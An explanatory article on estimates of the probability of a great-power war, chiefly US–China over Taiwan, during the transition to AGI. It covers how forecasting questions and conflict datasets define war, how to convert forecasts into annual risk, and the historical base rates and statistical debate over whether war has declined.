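# Estimates of the Probability of Great-Power War During the Transition to AGI

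## What do these estimates try to measure?

A great-power war is a war between states that are among the few strongest militarily, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Scholars and forecasters have long estimated the probability of such a war. More recently, analysts of artificial intelligence have asked how probable it is in the years when artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. In this usage, the transition to AGI runs from now until such systems exist and people have seen their first military and economic effects.

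Most of the available estimates are for related questions. For example, forecasters ask whether the United States and China will be at war before 2035, or whether China will invade Taiwan by the end of next year. Neither question mentions AI. To apply such an estimate to the transition, a reader needs to know which event and dates it covers and how to rescale it to a different period.

### Taiwan and the American commitment

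Forecasters also consider wars between other pairs of great powers plausible, not just one between the United States and China. In autumn 2025, users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gave a 12% chance to a US–China war before 2035 and the same chance to a China–India war by 2035. They gave 9% to a US–Russia war before 2050 and only 2% to a China–Russia war by 2035 (question by havlickova.blanka, 2021). The US–China pair gets most of the attention partly because the two countries are the leading military powers and the main competitors in AI, and partly because their dispute has a definite place where fighting could start.

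That place is Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people off the Chinese coast. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, recounts the history that makes compromise hard for both sides. Japan took the island from the Qing Empire in 1895 and lost it in 1945, when the Republic of China, then the government of the mainland, gained control. In 1949 the Communists won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic, and the defeated government retreated to Taiwan. The People's Republic has claimed the island ever since but has never controlled it. Its leaders say they prefer to unify peacefully, but they insist on the right to use force, as a separate Congressional Research Service brief on Taiwan's defence (2026) notes. Taiwan also supplies more than 60% of the world's semiconductors, according to Re:Russia's *Trump's Window*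 (2026), an analysis of a possible Chinese operation against the island, so a war there would immediately affect the AI industry.

The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Until 1979 it recognised the government in Taipei and had a defence treaty with it. It then switched recognition to Beijing and ended the treaty. It acknowledged, but did not adopt, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, and it still treats the island's status as undetermined, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive arms and to keeping the capacity to resist an attack on the island. The act does not oblige American forces to fight, and for decades presidents refused to say whether they would.

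Recent presidents have strained the US policy of ambiguity about defending Taiwan in opposite directions. Joe Biden pledged to defend the island militarily. Donald Trump, asked around the time of his May 2026 summit with Xi Jinping whether he would do so, said that only he knew the answer and complained about travelling 9,500 miles to fight a war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) compares the two positions and predicts more continuity in policy than Trump's remarks suggest. The Trump administration's 2025 National Security Strategy gives that prediction some support, since it called deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority, as the Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026. In polls over the past five years, about half of Taiwanese respondents thought that the United States would send soldiers after a Chinese invasion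 and about half did not, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*.

The ambiguity affects forecasters' estimates. The most likely path to a US–China war has two steps, a Chinese attack and an American decision to fight, so a forecaster has to multiply the chance of the attack by the chance that the US intervenes if it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forecasters both give the attack a 20% chance, but one thinks American intervention is 25% likely and the other 75%. Their estimates of war by this path would be 5% and 15%, a threefold difference that comes entirely from their views on intervention.

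### The 2027 date

Much public discussion of Taiwan focuses on 2027. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top US commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned that China could try to take control of Taiwan within the decade and would be ready within six years. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had instructed the People's Liberation Army to be ready to invade by 2027. Re:Russia reports that American strategists came to speak of a "Davidson window".

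The year 2027 also has a Chinese origin, as the centenary of the army's founding. Xi's target for that year is officially called the "Centennial Military Building Goal" (Erickson, 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) divides the target into three abilities. By 2027 the army must be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, counterbalance the United States in nuclear and other strategic domains, and deter and control other countries in the region. The Pentagon interprets this to mean that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

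All of this concerns what the army should be able to do, rather than what China's leaders intend to do. In March, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which speaks for the US intelligence agencies, stated that those leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. The only date Beijing publicly attaches to unification is 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the agencies' assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's remark, which mistook an order to be ready for a plan to attack.

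By October US officials had gone a little further and thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They cited military delays and Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028, but thought China might consider force afterwards if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party won again. Some analysts also expect a delay because anti-corruption purges have removed most of China's top commanders. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, whom Re:Russia quotes, disagrees, arguing that the timeline has not changed and that fewer people are left to advise against the risk.

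If the army meets its readiness target, one obstacle to an attack will be gone from 2027 onwards. That is a reason to think the years from 2027 are somewhat more dangerous than the earlier ones, but not to expect an attack in 2027 rather than in 2029 or 2033.

### Four events that forecasts keep apart

A "Taiwan war" in a headline can stand for any of several events, and their probabilities may differ a great deal.

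The mildest scenario is a quarantine or blockade. In a quarantine, Chinese authorities begin to inspect ships and gradually require them to get Beijing's permission to enter Taiwanese ports, while most cargo still gets through. This becomes a blockade once Chinese forces stop ships that lack permission, and in the most forceful version they also strike ports and airports. Re:Russia, which draws on scenarios from several think tanks, stresses that China could begin well below the formal threshold of war and watch the reaction before each step. It considers this far more plausible than a direct invasion.

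An invasion means troops landing on the island to seize it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence judges that Chinese officials recognise this would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. An option in between is what the US Department of Defense calls a firepower strike, a bombardment with or without a landing to follow. A question limited to invasion could therefore resolve as "no" even if China were firing missiles at Taipei.

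A US–China clash is an exchange of fire between the two countries' forces, whereas neither of the other two events requires American forces to fire at all. A clash may be over within hours, and even deadly clashes between large powers can stay small. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought along their disputed border in 2020–21, as 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* notes, but the two countries did not go to war.

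A US–China war is sustained fighting between the two countries. The line between a clash and a war depends on a forecasting question's resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it resolves as yes or no. *Will the US and China be at war by July 4th?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, required either a declared war or an "active, sustained military conflict" and excluded minor skirmishes, cyber warfare and economic sanctions. Other questions set a minimum number of deaths instead.

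A war between American and Chinese forces includes a clash between them, so the probability of a war cannot exceed the probability of a clash over the same period. This is the only guaranteed ordering among these probabilities. No such ordering holds between the war and the events on Taiwan, because China could invade while the United States stayed out, and the two navies could fight in the South China Sea without any attack on Taiwan. Treating a forecast of invasion as a forecast of great-power war therefore assumes that the United States will fight.

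### From a date on the calendar to a yearly risk

Nobody knows how long the transition to AGI will last. Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from the late 2020s to around the middle of the century, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they define AGI differently. A forecaster who defines it as a system that passes a fixed set of tests will name an earlier year than one who requires it to outperform professionals in every occupation. Forecasts of war also have different end dates, so analysts compare them by converting each into an annual hazard, the probability that war breaks out in a given year if it has not broken out before.

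The conversion works through the chance of peace. If the probability of war within T years is P, the probability of peace throughout is 1 − P. If the annual hazard is the same number h every year, peace has to survive T separate years, and the chance of that is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. Setting the two equal and solving for h gives

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

and the way back, from a hazard to a probability over any number of years, is

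P = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

*Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021), for example, is a Metaculus question that stood at 15% in mid-November 2025, with 575 forecasters and about 9.1 years left to run. That implies an 85% chance of peace over the whole period. If the risk is the same every year, the annual chance of peace is 0.85^(1/9.1), or about 0.982, so the annual hazard is about 1.8%. Over a five-year transition, the chance of peace is 0.982^5, or about 0.915, and the chance of war is about 8.5%.

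The same hazard produces very different totals for shorter and longer transitions:

| Length of the transition | Chance of a US–China war at about 1.8% a year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.5% |
| 5 years | 8.5% |
| 10 years | 16% |
| 25 years | 36% |

Two analysts who agree on the risk of great-power war in each year can still give estimates that differ tenfold, just because one expects AGI in 2028 and the other expects it around 2050.

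Dividing 15% by 9.1 would have given 1.6% a year, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails over long periods. For example, 80,000 Hours starts from a historical rate of about two great-power wars a century, or 2% a year, and estimates the risk over the next 80 years. Multiplying 2% by 80 would give an impossible 160%, while the formula gives about 80%.

Its author adds that the real risk is neither constant over time nor independent from one year to the next, which is the conversion's main weakness when applied to the transition. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead through AI might start a preventive war. AI might also make war less likely, and Taiwan's electoral calendar shifts the risk between years for unrelated reasons. It is unclear from the 15% total how forecasters spread the risk over the years. Suppose that the five years of transition fall within the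 9.1 years and are each three times as dangerous as the remaining ones. The transition then accounts for about 12% of the 15% total. If they are only a third as dangerous, it accounts for less than 5%. The 8.5% figure follows from assuming that the transition makes no difference, so it is best read as a starting point that an analyst then adjusts using a judgment about AI.

Crowd forecasts also don't always provide consistent totals to convert. Metaculus forecasters gave 15% both on the question about 2035 and on a similar question about a US–China war before 2050. Taken literally, these forecasts imply no chance of a first war between 2035 and 2050. The two figures probably match because the later question had a different and much smaller crowd of only 60 forecasters.

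### Where the numbers come from and how to score them

Crowd forecasts such as those on Metaculus combine the probabilities of many people who answer the same question without trading. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. Surveys collect the judgments of a chosen group, often scholars or former officials, usually at one moment. Financial prices are less direct. Investors who fear a war will pay less for exposed shares and more for insurance, and an analyst has to work out how much of a price movement that fear caused. Scenarios describe one possible course of events in detail, sometimes with dates, and their writers do not always say how likely they think it is. Individual analysts also publish estimates that draw on several of these sources. One at 80,000 Hours puts the chance of some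 kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three.

Two standard ways to check whether forecasters deserve trust are calibration and the Brier score. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events they give 10% should occur. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 15% forecast of war scores 0.0225 if there is no war and 0.7225 if there is one. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

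Both checks need many resolved questions, and great-power wars are rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of such a war at 1% and another puts it at 3%. Ten years of peace would surprise neither, since the first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 74%. Their average scores over the decade would be 0.0001 and 0.0009. Yet over a 25-year transition, the first forecaster's estimate implies a 22% chance of war and the second's implies 53%.

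## What counts as a great-power war?

Counting past great-power wars or forecasting future ones requires deciding which states are great powers and how much fighting between them amounts to a war. Scholars who compile datasets of past conflicts have defined both, and forecasting platforms have borrowed their definitions, often with important changes.

### How conflict datasets define war

The best-known dataset of wars, from the Correlates of War project, lists a conflict as an inter-state war if the armed forces of two or more states engage in sustained combat and at least 1,000 of their personnel die in battle within twelve months. Civilian deaths don't count towards the total. A state counts as a participant if it sent at least 1,000 troops into combat or lost at least 100 in battle, so two great powers can appear on opposite sides of a war even if few of their soldiers killed each other.

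The project also keeps a list of major powers. The current members are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. India has never been on it. A war between China and Japan would therefore count as a great-power war, but a war between China and India would not, even though both countries have nuclear weapons and more than a billion people.

Forecasters differ on which states count as great powers. A commenter on *War between the US and China*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed a Metaculus question about war between members of a group that included Germany, India, Japan and South Korea as well as the United States and China. The commenter thought it very misleading to use the forecast as evidence about a US–China war, because war between so many other pairs could make the question resolve as yes (a group of ten states contains 45 pairs).

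The Correlates of War project has a second dataset, Militarized Interstate Disputes, for confrontations short of war. It grades the hostility of each dispute on a five-point scale: no military response, a threat of force, a display of force, a use of force, and war. A blockade is a use of force even if nobody dies. War still requires 1,000 battle deaths, so a skirmish that kills two soldiers and a battle that kills 900 are both graded as uses of force, though the dataset records the death toll separately.

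The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden has a lower threshold, recording an armed conflict once fighting has killed 25 people in a calendar year and calling it a war at 1,000. Its count of battle-related deaths includes civilians killed in the fighting. The two sides must also have a stated dispute over territory or government, which excludes some deadly incidents.

Project Mars, a dataset that Our World in Data uses for its charts, includes only wars that caused at least 500 deaths in total and were fought between states with "differentiated militaries and clear frontlines". Most land wars of the past two centuries fit that description. A war fought with ships, aircraft and missiles across the western Pacific might not have a clear frontline, so coders would have to decide how literally to apply the rule.

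### Four borderline cases

The Korean War is the clearest case of American and Chinese forces fighting a war against each other. Chinese troops entered in October 1950 and fought the US-led force until the armistice of July 1953. About 34,000 Americans died in battle, and China's own count of its dead is above 180,000. Neither government declared war on the other, and Beijing called its soldiers volunteers. The death toll is far above every threshold, so the only doubt is whether China was a great power at the time. The Correlates of War list counts China as one from 1950. If the list instead started from China's first nuclear test in 1964, Korea would be classed as a war between a great power and a lesser one, which would change any count of great-power wars since 1945.

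The Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 present the opposite difficulty. Both states were on the list and both had nuclear weapons, but few people died. In March their border troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River. The fighting killed about 60 Soviet soldiers, and estimates of Chinese deaths run from a few dozen to several hundred. The disputes dataset classes the clashes as a use of force, and they meet Uppsala's threshold for an armed conflict, but neither source counts them as a war. Yet Soviet officials hinted that year at a nuclear strike on China, so a conflict's death toll can be a poor guide to how dangerous it was.

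India and Pakistan fought for about two months in Kashmir in the Kargil conflict of 1999. India counts 527 of its own dead, and in 2010 the Pakistani army published the names of 453 of its dead. The official figures total 980, just under the 1,000 battle deaths that the Correlates of War project requires for a war. Other estimates of Pakistani losses are much higher, and the project does list Kargil as a war, though not as a great-power war. The classification of a short conflict can therefore depend on whose casualty figures the coders believe.

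In Syria, it was unclear whether the Russians fighting US forces were acting for the Russian state. In February 2018 a pro-government force that included Russian mercenaries from the Wagner group attacked a position held by American special forces and their Syrian allies. US aircraft and artillery destroyed much of the attacking force. No Americans died. Moscow at first acknowledged that about five Russian citizens might have died, while some press reports put the number in the hundreds. Russian officers had told their US counterparts that the attackers were not theirs. A coder who accepts that the mercenaries were private citizens would not record a clash between the two states.

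### The wording of war questions

Metaculus advises question writers to ask about well-defined facts and avoid questions such as "When will the United States collapse?" The question "Will there be a war?" is also poorly defined, so the site's war questions are based on the number of deaths.

Metaculus' *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* resolves as yes if fighting between the two countries kills at least 1,000 people in total within one calendar year. It uses Uppsala's definition of battle-related deaths and excludes deaths in fighting between one of the countries and an ally of the other. Metaculus' *China-India War by 2035* uses the same wording with the names changed. The US–China question by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL belongs to the same project on nuclear risk, so it very probably applies the same test.

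The exclusion of allies could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Suppose China invades and loses 20,000 soldiers, nearly all to Taiwanese fire, while American and Chinese forces kill 900 of each other's personnel. Under this wording, that would not count as a US–China war. The Correlates of War project would list both countries as participants in a war if the United States had lost 100 people or sent 1,000 into combat. Whoever resolved the question would also have to establish which country's missile sank each Chinese ship, which might take years.

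Counting deaths by calendar year can also miss a war. If fighting began on 10 December and killed 700 people by New Year and 600 more in January, neither year would reach 1,000, although 1,300 people had died in under two months. Manifold's *Which of these military conflicts will "turn hot" next?* relied on Wikipedia's list of ongoing conflicts, and its creator warned traders that the death count resets at the new year. Manifold's *Will any Western countries go to war against each other before 2070?* repeats Metaculus criteria that avoid the problem by counting deaths over any 365-day period. It also accepts a declaration of war, or a clear consensus of international authorities that two countries are fighting one.

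Some questions set a much lower or higher bar. Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China* (2021) asks whether such conflicts will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050. As the title is worded, deaths from several small clashes over the decades could add up to a yes. A commenter on *War between the US and China* objected that 100 deaths is far too few to count as a war. Even that essay's scenario of a short, limited war assumed 25,000 American and Chinese deaths and more than 200,000 Taiwanese deaths.

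Manifold's *When will World War Three start?* uses a Metaculus definition that requires at least 10 million deaths and counts a country as involved if it has suffered 1,000 combat deaths or directly caused that many. Few questions link war to AI, but one listed beside Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025) is whether a World War III will have occurred in the five years after AGI. A forecast on that question would directly cover part of the transition, but not wars before AGI or wars too small to be world wars.

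A question writer can also leave it to human judgment whether a conflict counts as a war. Manifold's *IF there is a war between China and the United States* relies on a "consensus understanding" of war and requires a period of fighting, not "a single incident or even a brief spasm of violence", though its author says a very brief conflict might qualify if one side quickly achieved its goals. This approach could include a short, decisive war that a minimum death count would exclude, but traders have to predict the author's judgment as well as the event.

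### Clashes and invasions

Questions about clashes have much lower thresholds. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) covered Taiwan and China and closed on 1 October 2026. It required "two or more fatalities among the Forces of both sides (total, not each)", and counted militia and law enforcement officers as forces. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the national military forces, militia, and/or law enforcement personnel of India*, a similar question on China and India, required only one death, in "a hostile incident involving the use of force or weapons".

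Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, does not require any deaths in its rules for *China x India military clash by December 31, 2026*. Violent encounters between the two armies count, as does deliberate ramming that holes or sinks a military ship, but warning shots and minor dents do not. The rules treat the China Coast Guard as part of the Chinese military but exclude the Indian Coast Guard from India's, so whether a collision at sea counts could depend on which coast guard was involved.

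Two clashes between China and India would count under some of these definitions but not others. In June 2020, soldiers fought with stones and clubs in the Galwan Valley, and at least 24 died. In December 2022, they fought at Yangtse, where there were injuries but no reported deaths. The Polymarket rules list both as events that would count, but only Galwan would meet the RAND question's test. An older Metaculus question about a deadly US–China clash required gunfire or explosives, according to Beck, who wrote a prize-winning essay on nuclear risk for the site, so a clash like Galwan would not have met that requirement.

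Beck also found evidence that forecasters distinguish between a clash and a war. About two years ahead, they gave a deadly China–India clash before 2024 a 39% chance and a US–China clash 8%, a gap of 31 percentage points. For wars by 2035, the gap between the same pairs was only 6 points. His explanation was that many of the likely China–India clashes would be isolated border fights. At that rate, a China–India clash would have been over 90% likely within ten years, and the forecasts of war were well below that.

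Invasion questions have stricter conditions. Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* requires a large-scale, sustained operation involving an amphibious assault, an airborne operation or an occupation. It excludes blockades, isolated incidents and cyber operations. A user elsewhere on Manifold quoted a Metaculus test that required at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel on Taiwan, sent to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. Another user asked whether an attack on Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, would count. The Metaculus test would seem to exclude seizing Kinmen alone, although that would be the first Chinese conquest of Taiwanese-held territory since the 1950s.

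### One invented clash under each wording

In a hypothetical case, an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate collide in the South China Sea. Each crew believes the other rammed it deliberately, and they exchange missiles for twenty minutes. Sixty sailors die, 35 of them Chinese and 25 American. Both governments confirm the deaths, and the fighting stops. The table sets aside the questions' different deadlines and applies the Polymarket rules as if they covered the United States and China.

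| Definition or question | Result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | Not a war | Sustained combat and 940 more military deaths within twelve months |
| Militarized Interstate Disputes | Use of force | The same, to become a war |
| Uppsala | Not a war; possibly an armed conflict | 940 more deaths in the same year, and a stated dispute over territory or government |
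| Metaculus test of 1,000 deaths | No | 940 more deaths in the same calendar year |
| Metaculus question on 100 deaths | No | 40 more deaths at any time before 2050 |
| Manifold question on a US–China war | Almost certainly no | A declaration of war or sustained fighting |
| Polymarket's clash rules | Yes | Evidence that the whole event was an accident |
| Good Judgment Open | No | Two deaths in fighting between Chinese and Taiwanese forces |
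| Manifold question on an invasion | No | A large-scale assault on Taiwan |

This event would count only under the clash rules, even though it would be the deadliest fight between American and Chinese forces since the Korean War. An event like this could therefore be likely even when forecasts on the other questions are low. If it happened, forecasters would presumably raise their estimates of war immediately, because the following week might be the most dangerous period.

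The result also depends on how the sailors died. If 45 of them drowned after an accidental collision, before anyone fired, a coder could reasonably leave those deaths out. The battle toll would then fall to 15, below even Uppsala's lower threshold. In a partial precedent, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001 and the Chinese pilot died, but neither side fired.

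### Attacks that the wordings miss

Most of these questions do not cover cyberattacks. Good Judgment Open and the Manifold question on a US–China war both excluded them unless they accompanied a lethal confrontation. Manifold's *China vs Japan Conflict before 2027?* does give economic or cyber warfare its own answer, but the act must be official and widely acknowledged, and most states do not acknowledge their cyberattacks. The death-based questions would not help much either, because if malware shut down a power grid and hospital patients died, probably no one would classify those deaths as battle-related.

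Sabotage of AI facilities poses the same difficulty, even though it is among the hostile acts most closely connected with the transition to AGI. The nearest question is Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, copied from Metaculus, on whether any state will commit or threaten aggression against another before 2030, explicitly because of the target's real or supposed advances in AI. Its definition of aggression comes from a 1974 United Nations resolution, which centres on armed force and lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade.

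A missile strike on a data centre would fit the question's definition if the attacker cited the rival's AI programme as the reason. Malware that ruined a training run would fit it poorly, and a secret attacker would not explain its motives anyway. The question is also too broad to measure war, because a threat alone is enough for a yes answer.

Autonomous weapons create a different problem, because machines can fight without anyone dying. In March 2023 a Russian fighter jet struck an American drone over the Black Sea and forced it down without hurting anyone. Two navies could destroy hundreds of each other's uncrewed ships and aircraft and still be nowhere near 1,000 deaths. The China–Japan question on Manifold handles this better than most, because a military engagement counts if it sinks a vessel or brings down an aircraft. The World War III definition partly addresses the problem by counting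 deaths that a country causes as well as those it suffers. A state that attacked only with machines could then count as involved without losing anyone, but only if its machines killed enough people.

Some question writers have planned for disputes over who was responsible. If it was unclear whether the people involved belonged to a state's forces, Good Judgment Open would accept an accusation by any United Nations member other than China. It would also count a mixed group of soldiers and supposed civilians as forces. Under similar rules, the Wagner fighters in Syria would probably have counted as Russian. If credible reports described a clash that both governments denied, the RAND Forecasting Initiative let its administrators decide whether it counted.

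Governments can deny direct fighting for years. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against Americans in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew and kept quiet, partly to avoid pressure for a wider war. Nearly 300 Soviet personnel died. A forecasting question about whether US and Soviet forces would fight could easily have been resolved as "no" before the evidence came out.

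Forecasting questions about the largest possible wars can be resolved only if somebody survives and cares enough to do it. The invasion criteria in Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the United Kingdom respond* rely on reports by the Associated Press and *The New York Times*, and Metaculus' war questions rely on the press, governments and international bodies. Manifold's question about intercontinental missiles lets traders nominate an adjudicator if its creator is unavailable. These arrangements work for a limited war but may not work for a nuclear one.

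The difficulty affects forecasts even if the war never happens, because people who want a good score or a profit have no reason to care about outcomes that nobody will score or pay out. Suppose a trader thinks that war has a 10% chance and that half of all such wars would destroy the market. She then expects the market to survive to settle the contract in 95% of cases (90% peace and 5% survivable war). A contract that pays $1 if war occurs is therefore worth about 5.3 cents to her (5/95), and a forecast based on that price would put the risk of war at about half of what she believes it to be.

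## How often have great powers fought?

A simple way to estimate the risk of a great-power war is to ignore current events and ask how often great powers have fought before. Forecasters call this the outside view. It gives them a base rate, which they can adjust for AI and other differences between the present and the past.

In its notes, 80,000 Hours traces the usual figure of about two wars a century, or 2% a year, to the political scientists Jack Levy and Joshua Goldstein, who each counted the largest wars of roughly the past 500 years. At that rate, the chance of war over five years is 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5).

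Long stretches of peace are also fairly likely at this rate. If Korea counts as the last great-power war, 73 years had passed without another by 2026, and the chance of that is 0.98^73, or about 23%. The long peace is therefore only weak evidence that the risk has fallen since 1953.

### Stephen Clare's estimate

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, had earlier used this reasoning to forecast the risk of great-power war for the rest of the century. He considered two hypotheses. The first is that the risk is still 2% a year. The second is that something about the world after 1945 has made great-power war much rarer, and here he assumed the risk had fallen by 80%, to 0.4% a year.

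He then estimated the probability of each hypothesis, setting aside how long the peace since 1945 had lasted. He gave the unchanged risk 65%, mainly because the world still consists of independent states with no government above them, and the reduced risk 35%. The chance of going 77 years without a great-power war, as the world had by 2022, is 21% at the unchanged rate and 73% at the reduced one. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.14 and 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.26. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 35% for the unchanged risk and 65% for the reduced risk.

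Over the 77 years to the end of the century, the chance of war is 79% at the unchanged rate and 27% at the reduced one, with a weighted average of 45%. The same method gives about 22% by 2050 and just under 5% for a five-year window.

Clare also tried other starting weights. With 80% on the unchanged risk the result rose to 55%, and with 40% it fell to 35%. The result depends more on the size of the cut under the second hypothesis, which Clare assumed to be 80%. By the same steps, a cut of only half, to 1% a year, would give 65%, and a cut of 95% would give 29%. The historical record is too short to show which cut is right.

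To estimate the risk of the worst wars, Clare used a model of escalation from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. Braumoeller estimated that any given war has about a 1 in 200 chance of killing 30 million soldiers, roughly twice the battle deaths of the Second World War, and at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion. Clare doubled the second figure because wars also kill civilians. Wars of all kinds have begun about every two years, and at that rate about 38 more would begin by 2100. For the reduced-risk hypothesis, he cut the number of wars by 80% and halved the chance that a war escalates to extinction. His weighted estimates of the probability by 2100 were on the order of 10% for a war at least as bad as the Second World War, about 8% for one twice as severe, and about 1% for one that causes human extinction.

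The extinction figure is the weakest of these. Braumoeller's model assumes that all wars follow the same probability distribution, whoever is fighting, and extrapolates to wars hundreds of times larger than any on record. Clare himself doubted that the Second World War could have escalated far enough to kill every Australian farmer, and he later gave a range of 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety reviewed his original numbers and gave lower estimates for two of them, putting the chance of any great-power war this century at 23.5% and of extinction at 0.1%.

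But Clare's estimate of the chance of war before 2050 is 8 percentage points above his base-rate figure. The 80,000 Hours profile's one-in-three estimate is more precisely 30%, for a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. He chose the higher number partly because of crowd forecasts and increased tension between these countries.

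### Has war declined?

Clare's starting weights reflect an unresolved argument. In 1986, the historian John Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "Long Peace", and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker made the idea famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker argues that modern states, commerce and cosmopolitan values have made people less violent. His main measure is war deaths relative to population. According to National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike*, the rate fell from 70 per 100,000 people in nineteenth-century France to 60 in the first half of the twentieth century and about 0.3 in recent years.

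Braumoeller thought this was the wrong measure. World population has grown so fast that deaths per head would probably fall even if governments were as ready to fight as ever. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, a summary of his research, he instead counted how often states used force against each other and divided by the number of pairs with some reason to fight, which leaves out pairs like Bolivia and Botswana. He found essentially no change over 200 years, though there were large swings within that period. In a passage of his 2019 book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he reports that the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

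For the very largest wars, Braumoeller calculated that peace would have to last about 150 years to establish a trend. At a 2% annual rate, the chance of going 148 years without such a war is about 5% (0.98^148), the conventional threshold for statistical significance. He was also worried about escalation. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated that a war that has killed 1,000 soldiers has a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the countries fighting it as the First World War.

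The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He tested a model that Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s, in which wars begin at random at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a power law, so that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. Clauset estimated that α is 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare.

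Clauset defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, meaning at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years afterwards. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated many histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical record. About 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

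Because Clauset kept the real starting dates, this simulation could detect only a change in the size of wars. He tested their timing separately and found it consistent with a constant rate. He claims only that the data rule out a dramatic shift, not that nothing has changed. In *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, published in Nautilus, he added that a model including who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

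Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years with more than 3,000 casualties each. The distribution of casualties had such a heavy tail that its average looked infinite, which means that a single enormous war can outweigh all the earlier ones. They got a finite average by capping casualties at the world population. For large conflicts, this average was about twice the one in the historical record, which suggests that the next war could be worse than we would expect from past wars.

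Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts killing at least five million people were an average of 93 years apart, with a typical deviation of 114 years, so they considered 60 years without one far too short to show a decline. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, the chance of going at least 60 years without one is about 52%. But when Cirillo and Taleb scaled past deaths to today's population, as Pinker does, the average gap shrank to 35 years, which would lower that chance to about 18%. How surprising the long peace looks therefore depends partly on whether deaths are measured relative to population.

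Cirillo later wrote in *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. That claim is too strong for great-power wars. In Clare's calculation, 77 years of peace was about 3.5 times as likely at the reduced rate of war as at the unchanged one. This evidence isn't proof, but it was enough to reverse the weights he gave the two rates.

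Other statisticians do find a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths rather than just the largest wars, and identified 1950 as the most likely date of a shift towards smaller wars. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel attribute some of the sceptics' results to the Correlates of War data. For the nineteenth century, that dataset leaves out states that Britain and France did not recognise, so it lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was and hides a later decline.

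Spagat and his co-authors used Project Mars instead, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that wars began much less often after 1950. They attribute the decline mainly to the Korean War, in which each side tried to conquer the other's half of the peninsula and failed after enormous losses. They argue that the superpowers learned from this to keep their conflicts limited. This history is more relevant to great-power war than the statistics are, because it directly concerns the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The data also end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which began the largest war in Europe since 1945.

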